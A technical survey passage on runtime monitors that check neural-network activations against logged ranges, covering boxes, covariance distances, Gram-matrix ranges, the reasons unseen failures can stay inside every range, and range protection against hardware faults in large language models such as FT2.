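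Zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides, can also follow a slanted cloud of data. For example, the line from (1, 1) to (9, 9) is a very thin zonotope. But *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) notes that no general algorithm builds a zonotope directly from an arbitrary set of points. The fallback is to draw a box first and convert it, which keeps the empty corners. Wu and colleagues considered zonotopes but chose boxes, partly because the calculations are simpler. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) compared ways of simplifying zonotopes in monitors for data streams, not neural-network activations. With all but one method, keeping more of a zonotope's variables made the monitor more precise, so an engineer still has to choose between more precision and less computation.

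### Distances that use covariance

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan illustrate the problem with a slanted ellipse of data and a novel vector outside it. Both of the vector's values are within the ranges of their units. A standard remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the average while taking into account how the units vary together:

$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (a-\mu)}.$$

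Here $\mu$ is the vector of average activations and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. For a single unit, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean.

The nine logged vectors lie exactly on a line, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. If a little scatter reduced the correlation between the units from 1 to 0.95, with the same means and standard deviations, (9, 9) would have a distance of 1.6 and (1, 9) would have a distance of 9.8. Both vectors are the same Euclidean distance from the centre of the square.

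This detects combinations that break a linear relationship, even one that involves many units. It does not help with the three-unit example, where the covariances are all zero and (1, 1, 1) gets the same distance as the four logged vectors.

The matrix has 820 different entries for 40 units and 156 million for 17,664 values, and checking a vector takes time proportional to $d^2$. The log must contain more vectors than there are units, or the matrix has no inverse. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, too few for a layer of 512 units. False alarms are easier to control than with octagons, because the engineer can calibrate a single threshold.

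The distance can, however, hide a deviation in a single unit. An activation four standard deviations from its mean is outside most ranges logged on a few thousand inputs, but with 40 uncorrelated units it adds only 16 to a squared distance that averages 40 on normal inputs. An engineer who switches from ranges to distances may therefore detect unusual combinations but miss some unusual values that the ranges would have caught.

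### Limits on products of activations

Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, kept minimum-maximum ranges but applied them to products of activations. For two channels $i$ and $j$ of a layer, they multiply the activations at each position $k$ in the image and add up the products:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}.$$

The table of these sums is called a Gram matrix. An entry is large when both channels respond strongly in the same places. The diagonal entries, where $i = j$, each involve only one channel.

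Suppose two channels, each with a single position, have produced (5, 1) and (1, 5). A box accepts (5, 5). The product was 5 in both logged cases and is now 25, so a range on the product excludes (5, 5). But a range on products does not catch every unfamiliar combination. In the first example, (1, 9) has a product of 9, the same as (3, 3), and its squares are also within their ranges. In the three-unit example, (1, 1, 1) also passes.

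The monitor keeps separate ranges for each predicted class. If a value is above its maximum, the monitor divides the excess by that maximum to get a score, so a value of 25 scores 4 if the maximum was 5. It treats values below the minimum in the same way. It adds up the scores in each layer, divides each sum by that layer's average score on normal validation images, and adds the results across layers. It raises an alarm when this total is above a threshold that 5% of normal test images exceed.

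Sastry and Oore found that novel images could go undetected because many tiny activations added up to ordinary-looking sums. They therefore repeated the calculation with the activations raised to powers up to 10, which gives strong activations more weight, and took the corresponding root of each sum.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 different entries for each power. To reduce this number, Sastry and Oore add up each row of the table and put ranges on the 512 row sums. They report that this changes the results by less than 0.5%, and they used it for their main results. Each sum covers many pairs of channels, so it can stay within its range even when one pair is unusual.

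The table gives the percentage of novel inputs detected when 5% of normal inputs cause an alarm, for a ResNet classifier. SVHN is a dataset of photographs of house numbers, and LSUN contains pictures of scenes.

| Training data | Novel inputs | Softmax threshold | Covariance distance | Product ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 49.8 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
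| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 91.9 | 80.8 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 78.3 | 98.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 33.3 | 41.6 | 32.9 |

Lee and colleagues published this version of the covariance detector in 2018. It measures distance at several layers and uses examples of novel inputs to learn how much weight to give each layer. In this comparison, those examples came from the same dataset as the test, which is a considerable advantage. Product ranges needed only normal images and still did better than the competing methods in 15 of 24 main comparisons, did about equally well in 6 and came second in 3.

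The inputs in the last row are hard to detect because CIFAR-100 pictures show objects much like those in CIFAR-10. Product ranges missed two out of three of them and did no better than a softmax threshold. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that the method works poorly on inputs this similar to the training data. They also found the early layers much more informative than the late ones, whereas Henzinger and colleagues monitored layers near the output.

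A further test by Sastry and Oore suggests that the pairs contributed little to the good results on the other datasets. With ranges on single channels only, the method detected 95.4% of novel inputs, averaged over all the combinations except those of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. With ranges on pairs only, it detected 95.6%, and with both, 95.7%. Leaving out the division by each layer's average score had a much larger effect, reducing detection from 95.7% to 90.4%. Pairs helped more when the score measured the distance from the mean instead of the excess over a limit. They then raised detection from 86.6% to 90.1%, which was still below the 95.4% for ranges on single channels.

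For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, pairs of channels detected 32.9% of the CIFAR-100 images, slightly fewer than the 33.3% that single channels detected. One might expect pairs to help most with inputs like these, which are close to the training data and have familiar individual features.

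## Why an unseen failure can stay inside every range

Boxes, octagons and covariance distances all compare a network's activations with the logged ones, so none of them can detect a failure that leaves the activations as they usually are. An operator who takes a silent monitor as evidence that nothing new has gone wrong relies on an argument with four premises:

1. An unseen failure comes from an unusual input or an unusual state of the system.
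2. That input or state produces unusual activations.
3. The unusual activations appear in the monitored units.
4. At least one of them leaves its range.

Each premise is often true, but if any of them is false for a particular failure, the monitor raises an alarm only by luck. Suppose each premise holds for 90% of the failures for which the earlier ones hold. Then all four hold for about 66% of failures ($0.9^4$), and the monitor probably misses most of the remaining third. Nobody can measure these percentages for unseen failures, but experiments with known failures show how each premise can be false.

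### Mistakes on familiar inputs

Networks make mistakes even on ordinary inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether an input is unlike the training data from whether the network's answer is wrong, which many evaluations treat as the same question. They argue that a monitor's job is to find wrong answers, and that researchers have measured how well monitors detect unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for how well they do that job.

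A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. A ResNet-34 classifier got 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, it got 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% right. No obvious level of brightness separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. If a monitor flagged every image brightened by a factor of 3, more than half of its alarms would be false alarms on images the network got right. It would also miss the 6.3% of ordinary images that the network got wrong.

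To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They knew which dataset each image came from, so they could flag every unfamiliar image and no ordinary one, then count how many of the network's mistakes this caught. They paired each of three ordinary datasets with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with images altered to mislead the network. With two networks, this gave 54 combinations.

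The perfect detector's median recall was below 0.93 even with new classes, where every answer to an unfamiliar image is wrong. Its median recall was lower still with altered images, and many of its alarms there were for images the network had classified correctly.

The recall of 0.93 depends heavily on the mix of inputs. The ResNet-34 gets about 630 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong. If the inputs also include 10,000 images of unknown classes, a detector that catches all of those and nothing else catches 10,000 of 10,630 mistakes, or 94%. If only 1% of inputs are of unknown classes, which is more like ordinary use, 10,000 inputs include 100 of unknown classes and about 624 mistakes on known ones. The same detector then catches 100 of 724 mistakes, or 14%. For a network with this accuracy, most failures come from known classes unless inputs of unknown classes are common.

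The first premise is true by definition if every input the network gets wrong counts as unusual, but then nothing guarantees that such an input produces unusual activations. In the hardware tests by Geissler and colleagues, none of 1,000 fault-free images produced activations outside the ranges, although AlexNet probably misclassified hundreds of them.

Ranges do sometimes catch mistakes on ordinary inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, and the box monitor had the highest recall for the network's mistakes, though not for unfamiliar inputs. On average, a simple version with one box per class caught 75% of mistakes, and 68% of its alarms were correct. Those averages come from the same 54 combinations, in which unfamiliar images were far more common than they would be in most applications.

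### Errors that are normal in the log

A monitor built from a log treats everything in the log as normal, including mistakes. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Guérin and colleagues plotted the activations with UMAP, a method that reduces each long vector to two numbers and is designed to preserve the distances between vectors. Correctly classified images formed compact groups, but many of the misclassified ones lay far outside, so including them made a box much larger.

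Leaving those images out of the log raised the box monitor's average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but statistically clear across the 54 combinations. Leaving them out takes almost no extra work, since the training images already have labels.

Filtering out misclassified images works only if somebody knows the correct answers. A log from a system in daily use usually has no labels, so the engineer cannot tell which records to remove. Wrong labels cause a worse problem. Suppose the people labelling a set of traffic signs marked every 80 km/h sign with worn paint as a 30. The network learns to classify such signs as 30. Its outputs match the labels, so the filter keeps all these images, and their activations help to set the ranges for the class "30".

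When the network later processes an image of a worn 80 sign, it makes the same mistake and produces the same kind of activations. These activations may lie in the middle of their ranges, where tighter limits would not catch them. A longer log would only add more examples of the error. The usual tests would not reveal it either if the same labellers had labelled the test images.

A fault that lasts through the whole logging period has a similar effect. If a camera was slightly out of focus in every logged image, the ranges come from activations on blurred images, and the monitor might not raise an alarm until someone repairs the camera.

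### Evidence that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual activations

The best support for the second premise comes from *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), which recorded the average activation of each unit in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet photographs, the average was nearly the same for every unit. For iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals, limited to classes not in ImageNet, the averages differed widely from unit to unit, and some were much higher than normal. Two datasets of scenes and one of textures gave the same pattern.

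High activations can make the network's class scores too high and its answer to an unfamiliar image too confident. ReAct therefore caps every activation in this layer at the same upper limit before the network calculates its scores. The detector then combines the class scores into one number, the energy score, and raises an alarm if it is low. The table gives the share of novel inputs that the detector missed when 5% of normal inputs caused an alarm, averaged over the four datasets.

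| Upper limit set at | Value of the limit | Novel inputs missed | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | none | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99th percentile | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
| 95th percentile | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90th percentile | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 80th percentile | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65th percentile | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |

Clamping at the right level nearly halved the misses, so unusually high activations clearly contributed to the problem. But the best limit was 1.00, and 10% of normal activations are higher than that. 1% are higher than 2.25, and the highest logged activation would be higher still. A unit could therefore average twice its normal activation on novel images without leaving a minimum-maximum range. Sun and colleagues found activations that are unusual as a group, but a range check only detects individual activations outside their range.

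Sun and colleagues trace part of the effect to batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over the training data. These stored statistics don't fit novel images. When they recalculated the statistics from a batch of novel images, the activations looked much like normal ones. This suggests that some of the high activations come from statistics that don't fit the images, rather than from any unit's response to novelty. Recalculating them isn't a practical remedy, because it requires knowing which images are novel. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation also produced more erratic activations on novel images, so the effect isn't limited to batch normalisation.

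### Unusual states that look normal

If dust and debris block a rain gauge, no water enters and it reads zero. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, points out that zero is also the most common correct reading in most places on Earth, so a range check cannot detect the blockage.

The same thing can happen if a car's camera freezes and keeps sending its last image of a clear road. The network receives a normal image and produces normal activations. Its answer is wrong for the road the car is now on, even if it is correct for that image, and nothing in the activations shows this.

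A network can also turn an unfamiliar input into familiar activations by itself. Training rewards a classifier only for telling its classes apart. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, notes that naming one of $k$ classes takes only $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits, or 4 for ten classes. We would therefore expect a classifier to discard much of the information in an image. Real networks keep more than this minimum, since otherwise box monitors would hardly ever detect a new class, but training does not encourage them to keep the particular detail that makes an unknown object different.

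A network might distinguish cats from dogs mainly by the shape of the ears and the length of the muzzle. If it is shown a fox, the units that respond to these features may produce values that were also logged for some cat or dog. A person might recognize the fox at once by its bushy red tail, but if no unit responds to tails, the tail doesn't affect any activation.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss such anomalies. This matters to an operator because, if the network has no unit for the new feature, the monitor will probably miss later foxes as well as the first.

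Garrepalli also cites an argument by Dietterich and Guyer that a common type of detector, which uses a network's highest class score, detects the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Ranges on ReLU units often miss this absence. If an object has none of the features that usually activate a unit, the unit outputs zero, which is inside its range if it was off for at least one logged input of the predicted class. The monitor can detect the absence only through units that were on for all of those inputs, because their lower limits are above zero.

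These cases need a different remedy from the empty regions of a box in the previous section. Henzinger and colleagues attribute a miss to a box that is too coarse. They assume that different classes produce different activations, so no logged vector should lie near the wrongly accepted one, and a tighter shape could exclude it. But if the network gives a fox activations like a cat's, logged cat vectors surround the fox's vector, and a shape tight enough to exclude the fox would also exclude cats.

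Garrepalli proposes a way to find out which of the two problems a detector has. A second classifier, called an oracle, is trained on labelled examples of known and novel classes to separate them using only the activations. If even the oracle fails, the activations probably lack the necessary information, and the engineer should change the network or monitor another layer. If the oracle succeeds where the ordinary detector fails, the activations contain the information but the detector isn't using it. When Garrepalli applied the test to several leading detectors, both the activations and the scoring needed improvement. Because the oracle needs examples of the novel classes, it is suited to testing detectors in the laboratory, not to use in deployment.

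### Failures outside the monitored units

An engineer has to choose which layers to monitor, and a failure may show only in a layer that isn't monitored. Sun and colleagues found that early layers separated familiar from novel images less well than the last hidden layer, which supports monitoring near the output. However, Sastry and Oore found the opposite for their product ranges.

Information can also get lost on the way to the output. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the small weights a network learns in training suppress features that don't help to separate the known classes but could reveal an unknown one. Suppose a unit has never exceeded 1.5 in the log and outputs 5 for an unfamiliar object. If a unit in the next layer gives it a weight of 0.01, the extra 3.5 adds only 0.035 to the second unit's sum. A range on the first unit catches the object, but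 a range on the second almost certainly does not. Rabinowitz and colleagues report that their detector needs the values from both before and after this multiplication.

Faults that occur after the last monitored value are harder to catch. Chen and colleagues compared Ranger with an earlier defence by Hong and colleagues, which replaces ReLU with tanh. The output of tanh is always between −1 and 1, so a huge value cannot pass through it. Networks with ReLUs became more resistant to faults, but those that already used tanh gained nothing and still suffered harmful faults, because a fault can corrupt a number after tanh has produced it. A monitor that checked only the outputs of tanh would miss such a fault, since those outputs would all be between −1 and 1.

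Failures can also occur in the ordinary software that runs after the network. A classifier outputs the number of a class, and another program looks up its name. If an update to that program shifts the names in its list by one place, the program reports a 50 km/h sign as 60 km/h. The network has classified the sign correctly, so a monitor on its activations has nothing to detect.

Some researchers exclude parts of the hardware from their tests. Chen and colleagues assume that no faults occur in the processor's control logic, reasoning that it takes up only a small part of the chip. This assumption was common in 2020 but now looks risky, because Tung and colleagues found in 2026 that defects in scheduling circuits could corrupt much of a processor core's output.

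A monitor that examines one input at a time also misses failures in which each value is normal on its own. One zero from a rain gauge is normal, but weeks of zeros while all the surrounding gauges record rain suggest a blockage. Tematelewo tested four methods that compare a gauge with its neighbours in this way, using weather networks in Oklahoma and sub-Saharan Africa. Waiting longer before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but leaves a blocked gauge in service for longer. The methods worked well when gauges failed independently but badly when many neighbouring gauges failed together, as after a dust storm, because a blocked gauge's zeros then matched those of its neighbours.

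### Deviations too small to leave the range

Chen and colleagues argue from monotone operations that a fault with a large effect on the output must generally have caused a large change where it occurred, which supports the last premise.

A range check compares a faulty value with the logged range, not with the correct value, so it can miss a large error. In one layer of VGG-16, Geissler and colleagues logged activations of up to about 360. If a fault there turns 10 into 300, the answer may well change, but the value is still in range. The risk is greatest where one limit covers a whole layer, because a unit that never exceeds 20 then has the same limit as one that reaches 360.

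Many small changes can also add up to a large effect. If 1,000 units each output 0.1 too much and the next layer gives each a weight of 0.05, the sum rises by 5. A shift of 0.1 would rarely push a unit outside a range of 0 to 10. The argument from monotone operations is of little use here because it concerns a single fault passing through the network.

A small change in scores can make a classifier fail. If the correct class has a score of 5.1 and another class has 5.0, raising the second score by 0.2 changes the answer, even if both scores normally range from 0 to 30. The monitor also checks each unit's range separately, so it accepts unusual combinations of values that are each normal on their own. An attacker who knows about the monitor can deliberately keep the activations within their normal ranges.

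### A steering angle of the wrong sign

Chen and colleagues describe a fault in a steering network that shows how much the placement of the ranges matters. The network calculated an angle of 156.58 degrees from a camera image. A hardware fault during the calculation changed the angle to −46.47 degrees, an error of 203.05 degrees. With Ranger in place, the same fault produced an angle of 156.91 degrees, an error of 0.33 degrees.

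Ranger changes only out-of-range values, so at least one internal value must have left its range, and a monitor on the same values would have raised an alarm.

A monitor that checked only the final angle might have missed the error, depending on the angles in its log, which the example does not give. If the log came from a test track with bends in only one direction and held angles from 0 to 170 degrees, the wrong angle, −46.47, would be out of range. A log from ordinary roads would probably contain turns in both directions, so −46.47 could easily be in range. The wrong angle is closer to zero than the correct one, 156.58, so any range that extends equally far on both sides of zero and includes 156.58 also includes −46.47.

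One remedy is to put a range on the change in angle between consecutive images. Suppose the network processes thirty images a second and the angle never changes by more than 10 degrees from one image to the next in the log. If the angle was close to 156 degrees just before the fault, the change of about 200 degrees would be far outside this range.

This second check can also miss a failure that moves the angle by 1 degree per image in the wrong direction, because every angle and every change can stay within its range. After 203 images, or just under seven seconds, the error is as large as the one the earlier fault caused immediately. To catch this drift, the monitor must compare the angle with something else, such as the lane markings or the output of a second network that does not drift in the same way.

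### Frequency patterns in the activations

The activations during a failure may differ from normal ones in a way that minimums and maximums do not capture. Suppose a channel outputs 1, 5, 1, 5 at four neighbouring positions in one image and 1, 1, 5, 5 in another. Both series have the same minimum, maximum and average, but the values change more often in the first, so a measurement of frequency distinguishes them.

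Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, tested whether such patterns reveal mistakes. The host network was a ResNet-50 that classified CIFAR-10 images with 94% accuracy. At each of five places in it, the detector calculates three kinds of features:

- A short-time Fourier transform measures how strongly each frequency occurs in different stretches of the activations.
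- A wavelet transform measures how much the activations vary at fine and coarse scales.
- Four statistics describe the activations' average, spread, lopsidedness and share of extreme values.

These features become 112 numbers at each place. A small recurrent network processes the five sets one at a time, in order and in reverse, and outputs a probability that the ResNet-50's answer is wrong.

Unlike a range check, this detector learns from labelled failures. Its training began with images that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly or incorrectly, then added rotated, shifted and noisy images, and later images altered to mislead the network. Arunan J tested how well it detected ordinary mistakes, using AUROC with mistakes instead of novel inputs as the positive class.

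| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Softmax score | 50.5% |
| Energy score | 52.9% |
| Covariance distance | 32.7% |
| Spectral detector, first run | 90.9% |
| Spectral detector, second run | 50.0% |
| Spectral detector, third run | 96.2% |

Of the three runs, which started from different random values, two gave excellent results and one did no better than guessing, for an average of 79.0% and a standard deviation of 25.3 points. A detector whose training fails one time in three is unreliable, but an engineer with labelled mistakes to test it on could discard a failed run.

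It isn't clear that the frequency features explain the good runs. Arunan J's main hypothesis was that mistakes cause larger changes in the frequency pattern from one layer to the next. The average change was 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for correct ones, a difference of 1.9%. With 10,000 images this is statistically significant, but the two groups differ by only 0.16 standard deviations and overlap almost completely. If both followed a bell curve, the size of the change alone would give an AUROC of only about 55%. Removing the Fourier features from the first run's detector raised its score from 90.9% to 95.8%. Arunan J warns that the two versions trained for different lengths of time, so the higher score may not mean that the features do harm.

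The comparison itself is also open to doubt. A softmax score of 50.5% would mean the ResNet-50 was hardly more confident in its correct answers than in its mistakes, which would be odd for a classifier with 94% accuracy. Arunan J drew both the first training examples and the evaluation examples from mistakes on the validation images, without describing how the two sets were kept apart. If they overlapped, the high scores would partly reflect memorization of particular images. The method scored 51.9% on the smaller ResNet-18, and early trials on CIFAR-100 were inconclusive.

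The covariance distance had an AUROC of 32.7%, which means that mistakes tended to be closer to the average of the training data than correct answers were. If that result is sound, a monitor would have detected mistakes in this network better by flagging the most typical activations than by flagging unusual ones.

Arunan J did not include a range monitor in the comparison, so it is unknown whether the two successful runs caught mistakes that ranges would have missed. The detector also needs labelled examples, which is a more basic limitation for unseen failures. It learned from mistakes on CIFAR-10 and found mistakes on the same dataset, so the results do not show whether it would react to a frozen camera or a defective scheduling circuit.

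## Range checks on large language models

An image classifier runs once per image, whereas a large language model runs once for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in its response. The first run processes the whole prompt and outputs the first token. The model then adds this token to the text and runs again to produce the next one, repeating this until the response is complete.

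Llama-2-7B, used in several of the studies below, has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 activations per token. Checking a 1,000-token response therefore means comparing 131 million activations with their ranges. Normal inputs are also far more varied than photographs of traffic signs, since people ask the same model for recipes, contracts and program code in dozens of languages. Separate boxes for each predicted class are hardly practical, because the nearest equivalent of a class is the next token, and Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

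### False alarms in one response

The 32 layers have 131,072 units in total, and each unit has a lower and an upper limit, which makes 262,144 limits. A new normal value breaks any one limit with probability $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of logged values. With a log of 100 million tokens, the expected number of violations in a normal response of 1,000 tokens is

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{262{,}144}{100{,}000{,}001} \approx 2.6.$$

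If violations were independent, about 93% of normal responses would contain at least one. Reducing the average to one violation per 100 responses would take a log of about 26 billion tokens.

But violations tend to cluster, especially because the tokens of one response share a subject and a language. If 99 responses in 100 had no violations and the other had 262, the average would still be 2.6 per response, but only 1% of responses would cause an alarm.

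The calculation also assumes that all tokens are exchangeable. It is safer to assume this only of whole responses. If the log consists of 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each, a new response breaks a given limit with probability 1/100,001, so it breaks 2.6 different limits on average, the same as before. However, it may break the same limit at many tokens, so the number of violations can be higher.

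Even whole responses stop being exchangeable when people use the model for something that is not in the log. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with the language model OPT-6.7B, which answered questions about short passages. They set the limits using other material, such as tweets, programming problems and translations, and clamped any value outside them. The share of correct answers fell by 1.09–1.81% without any hardware fault, though the test used only 50 questions, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Clamping with such limits would do more harm than the faults, because the wrong limits affect every request, while flipped bits are rare and a single one spoiled 0.92–3.03% of answers in the unprotected models.

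### Huge values at start tokens and full stops

Some normal activations in language models are enormous. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines an outlier as an activation whose size is more than 1,000 times the average for its layer. In Llama-2-7B, these outliers occur in a few fixed units, such as 1415 and 2533. They appear mainly at the start token, which marks the beginning of a text, and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and underscores. Other language models show the same pattern.

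A few unusually large weights in the second layer produce the outliers. Each later layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the outliers persist through the middle of the network. Near the end, layers add large values of the opposite sign, which cancel the outliers out.

These values are part of how the model works. In a step called attention, the model updates each token's vector with a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, and the weights must add up to 1. The outliers draw most of the weight to tokens such as the start token, which contribute little information, so the update stays small. An and colleagues conclude that the outliers let the model scale its updates to suit the context. They also cite earlier work in which carelessly removing outliers severely damaged a model. Setting out-of-range values to zero is therefore risky here, although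 it worked well in floating-point image classifiers.

A range check can miss faults in units with outliers, because each unit's range has to include them. Suppose a unit outputs about 1,000 at the start token and between −2 and 2 at ordinary words. Its upper limit is then at least 1,000, so if a fault changes 1.5 to 900 in the middle of a sentence, the value stays in range and the monitor misses it. This affects only the few units with outliers if each unit has its own range, but if the whole layer shares one range, the limit of 1,000 applies to all 4,096 units.

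### Separate ranges for different tokens

An engineer can keep separate ranges for start tokens, for punctuation and similar tokens, and for all other tokens. The 900 in the example is then far outside the range for ordinary words.

Setting separate limits for each type of token causes more false alarms, because each type has a shorter log. A type that makes up a tenth of all tokens also makes up a tenth of the log, so normal tokens violate its limits about ten times as often as they would with a full log, but the monitor checks those limits only a tenth as often. Each type therefore adds the same 2.6 expected violations per response, for a total of 7.9 with three types.

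In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. A fixed start token has nothing before it, so its activations are the same every time, apart from rounding differences. Its ranges can therefore be extremely narrow, and any deviation larger than those differences points to a fault.

Keeping one set of ranges for the first token and another for the rest is simpler than keeping a set for each token type, but it groups full stops with ordinary words. Ranges by token type can also fail when only some full stops produce huge values, because the range for full stops then has to cover both huge and ordinary values.

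An and colleagues suggest preventing outliers instead, by changing the attention calculation. They found that this can make training faster and the finished model easier to compress. It should also narrow the model's ranges, but an operator would have to retrain an existing model to make this change.

### Limits from the first token

FT2 does not need a representative log because it sets new limits for every request. It was designed for hardware faults. Sun, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of such a fault with a passage about the Australian state of Victoria, which has 1,548 public schools and 63,519 full-time teachers. When asked for the number of teachers, a model with an injected fault answered 1548. The sentence was fluent and the number came from the passage, so a reader would have had little reason to doubt it.

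FT2 protects linear steps, in which the model multiplies a vector by a table of weights. It works as follows:

1. From the model's design, choose the linear steps whose results reach the next linear step without passing through an activation function or being scaled down. Those operations shrink large errors.
2. While the model processes the prompt and generates the first token, record the lowest and highest value at each chosen step. Replace any "not a number" with zero.
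3. Double both limits.
4. For every later token, clamp values that are outside the limits.

The selection rule comes from an experiment with GPT-J-6B in which Sun, Zhu and colleagues protected all but one type of linear step. Faults still led to a wrong answer 0.75–1.82% of the time when the unprotected type was one the rule would choose, compared with 0.29–0.38% when it was one the rule would skip.

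When FT2 did not double its limits, the Qwen2-7B model gave more wrong answers on mathematics problems than it did with no protection. The formula for false alarms suggests why. Suppose the prompt has 200 tokens, the response has 180, and FT2 protects 100 steps with two limits each. If prompt and response tokens were exchangeable, each new token would break each limit with probability 1/201, which gives about 180 violations in a single response. Clamping would then change many normal values. Multiplying the limits by 1.25 removed most of the harm, and larger factors made little difference.

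The main tests covered seven models, two sets of reading questions and one set of mathematics problems. Each run had one fault, which flipped one random bit, two random bits or one exponent bit. The table gives the share of faults that led to a wrong answer, averaged over all the tests.

| Protection | Faults leading to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Ranger | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | 0.81% |
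| FT2 | 0.25% |
| FT2 with limits from 20% of the training data | 0.20% |

Ranger, which did well on image classifiers, does badly on large language models because it protects only the outputs of activation functions. Global Clipper and MaxiMals, two range methods for image transformers, each leave some important linear steps unprotected. FT2 prevented 92.92% of the wrong answers and added 3.42% to the running time. Limits from training data were only slightly better, and logging them took up to 217.5 hours on one graphics processor.

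FT2 keeps one range per step for all units, so an outlier in one unit widens the range for all of them. These models stored numbers in a 16-bit format in which flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies a small value by 65,536. In an example by Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 0.0167 becomes 1,096. In a fault-free run of Vicuna-7B, a few values at one step were in the thousands, so the resulting limits would accept 1,096 in any unit at that step. Error rates were low, so such misses were probably uncommon in the tests or rarely changed an answer.

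FT2 cannot detect that a prompt is unusual, because it sets its limits from that prompt's activations. It also assumes at most one fault per request, but a permanently defective circuit could produce huge values during the first pass, and FT2 would then use them to set its limits. The tests used responses of only 60 or 180 tokens, so they don't show how well the limits would fit a response of many thousands of tokens that moves from prose to program code.

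### What other fault studies imply for ranges

A large error does the most damage just before normalisation, a step that rescales a vector according to its overall size. For example, a common form of normalisation divides the values 1, −1, 2 and −2 by the square root of their average square, 1.58, which gives 0.63, −0.63, 1.26 and −1.26. If a fault changes −2 to 1,000, the divisor becomes 500 and the results are 0.002, −0.002, 0.004 and 2. The fault has reduced the other three values almost to zero.

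Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that the parts of each layer in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B whose results go into normalisation were much more sensitive to errors than the others. This supports placing ranges before normalisation. After normalisation, and before the model applies its learned scaling, no value in a vector of 4,096 can be larger than 64, the square root of 4,096, so even a very large error leaves only a modest value for a range check to test.

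In the less sensitive parts, neither a few large errors nor many small ones did much harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors severely reduced performance. A range check on these parts would therefore flag the large errors, which do little harm, and might miss the medium-sized ones.

Xie and colleagues use checksums instead of ranges. They calculate the sum of a matrix multiplication's results a second time, directly from the inputs, which takes less computation. A mismatch between the two sums reveals an error even if every value is in range. Their circuit repeats the multiplication only if the number and size of the errors are likely to matter. In simulation, it needed 1.42% more chip area and 1.79% more power.

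Studies differ on how much harm faults do in the first pass, when the model processes the prompt and generates the first token. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports that faults injected into three models on thirteen tasks did more harm in this pass than later. Xie and colleagues also found prompt processing more sensitive, because the model stores results from it and reuses them for every later token. Sun, Zhu and colleagues leave this pass without range protection. They argue that it takes less than 9% of the running time and that, in OPT-6.7B, at most 0.41% of faults in it led to wrong answers after they replaced "not a number" values with zero. These results may not conflict with those of Xie and colleagues, who injected errors into integers, which have no "not a number" value to replace. Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing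 the two copies, which would protect the pass from which FT2 takes its limits.

Huang and colleagues found that steps producing a longer vector than they receive tend to dampen errors, and they would protect only the other steps. The FT2 rule, however, protects one of these error-dampening steps in Llama-2.

The published corruption rates from the FT2 tests and from Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) are not comparable, because the two studies inject and count faults differently. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai and colleagues flip bits in the instructions that a graphics processor executes. They argue that flipping bits directly in a layer's output, as the FT2 tests do, leaves out details of how the processor runs a model. They also count any changed token as silent data corruption. If a fault changes "Victoria has about 63,519 full-time teachers" to "The number of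 full-time teachers in Victoria is 63,519", they count a corruption, although the answer would be counted as correct in the FT2 tests.

The damage may be hardest to notice when there are few faults. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in model weights at rates from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$. At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were grammatical but had faulty reasoning, while at high rates the models produced malformed tokens that are easy to recognise as failures.

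For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, a bit-flip rate of $10^{-10}$ means about 11 flipped bits. Each has a one in sixteen chance of being a weight's highest exponent bit, so about half of such models have no flip in that position. Wen and colleagues did not test range checks, but a range check would be least likely to detect the damage in these models. Many of them would also answer normally.

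### Capping one direction

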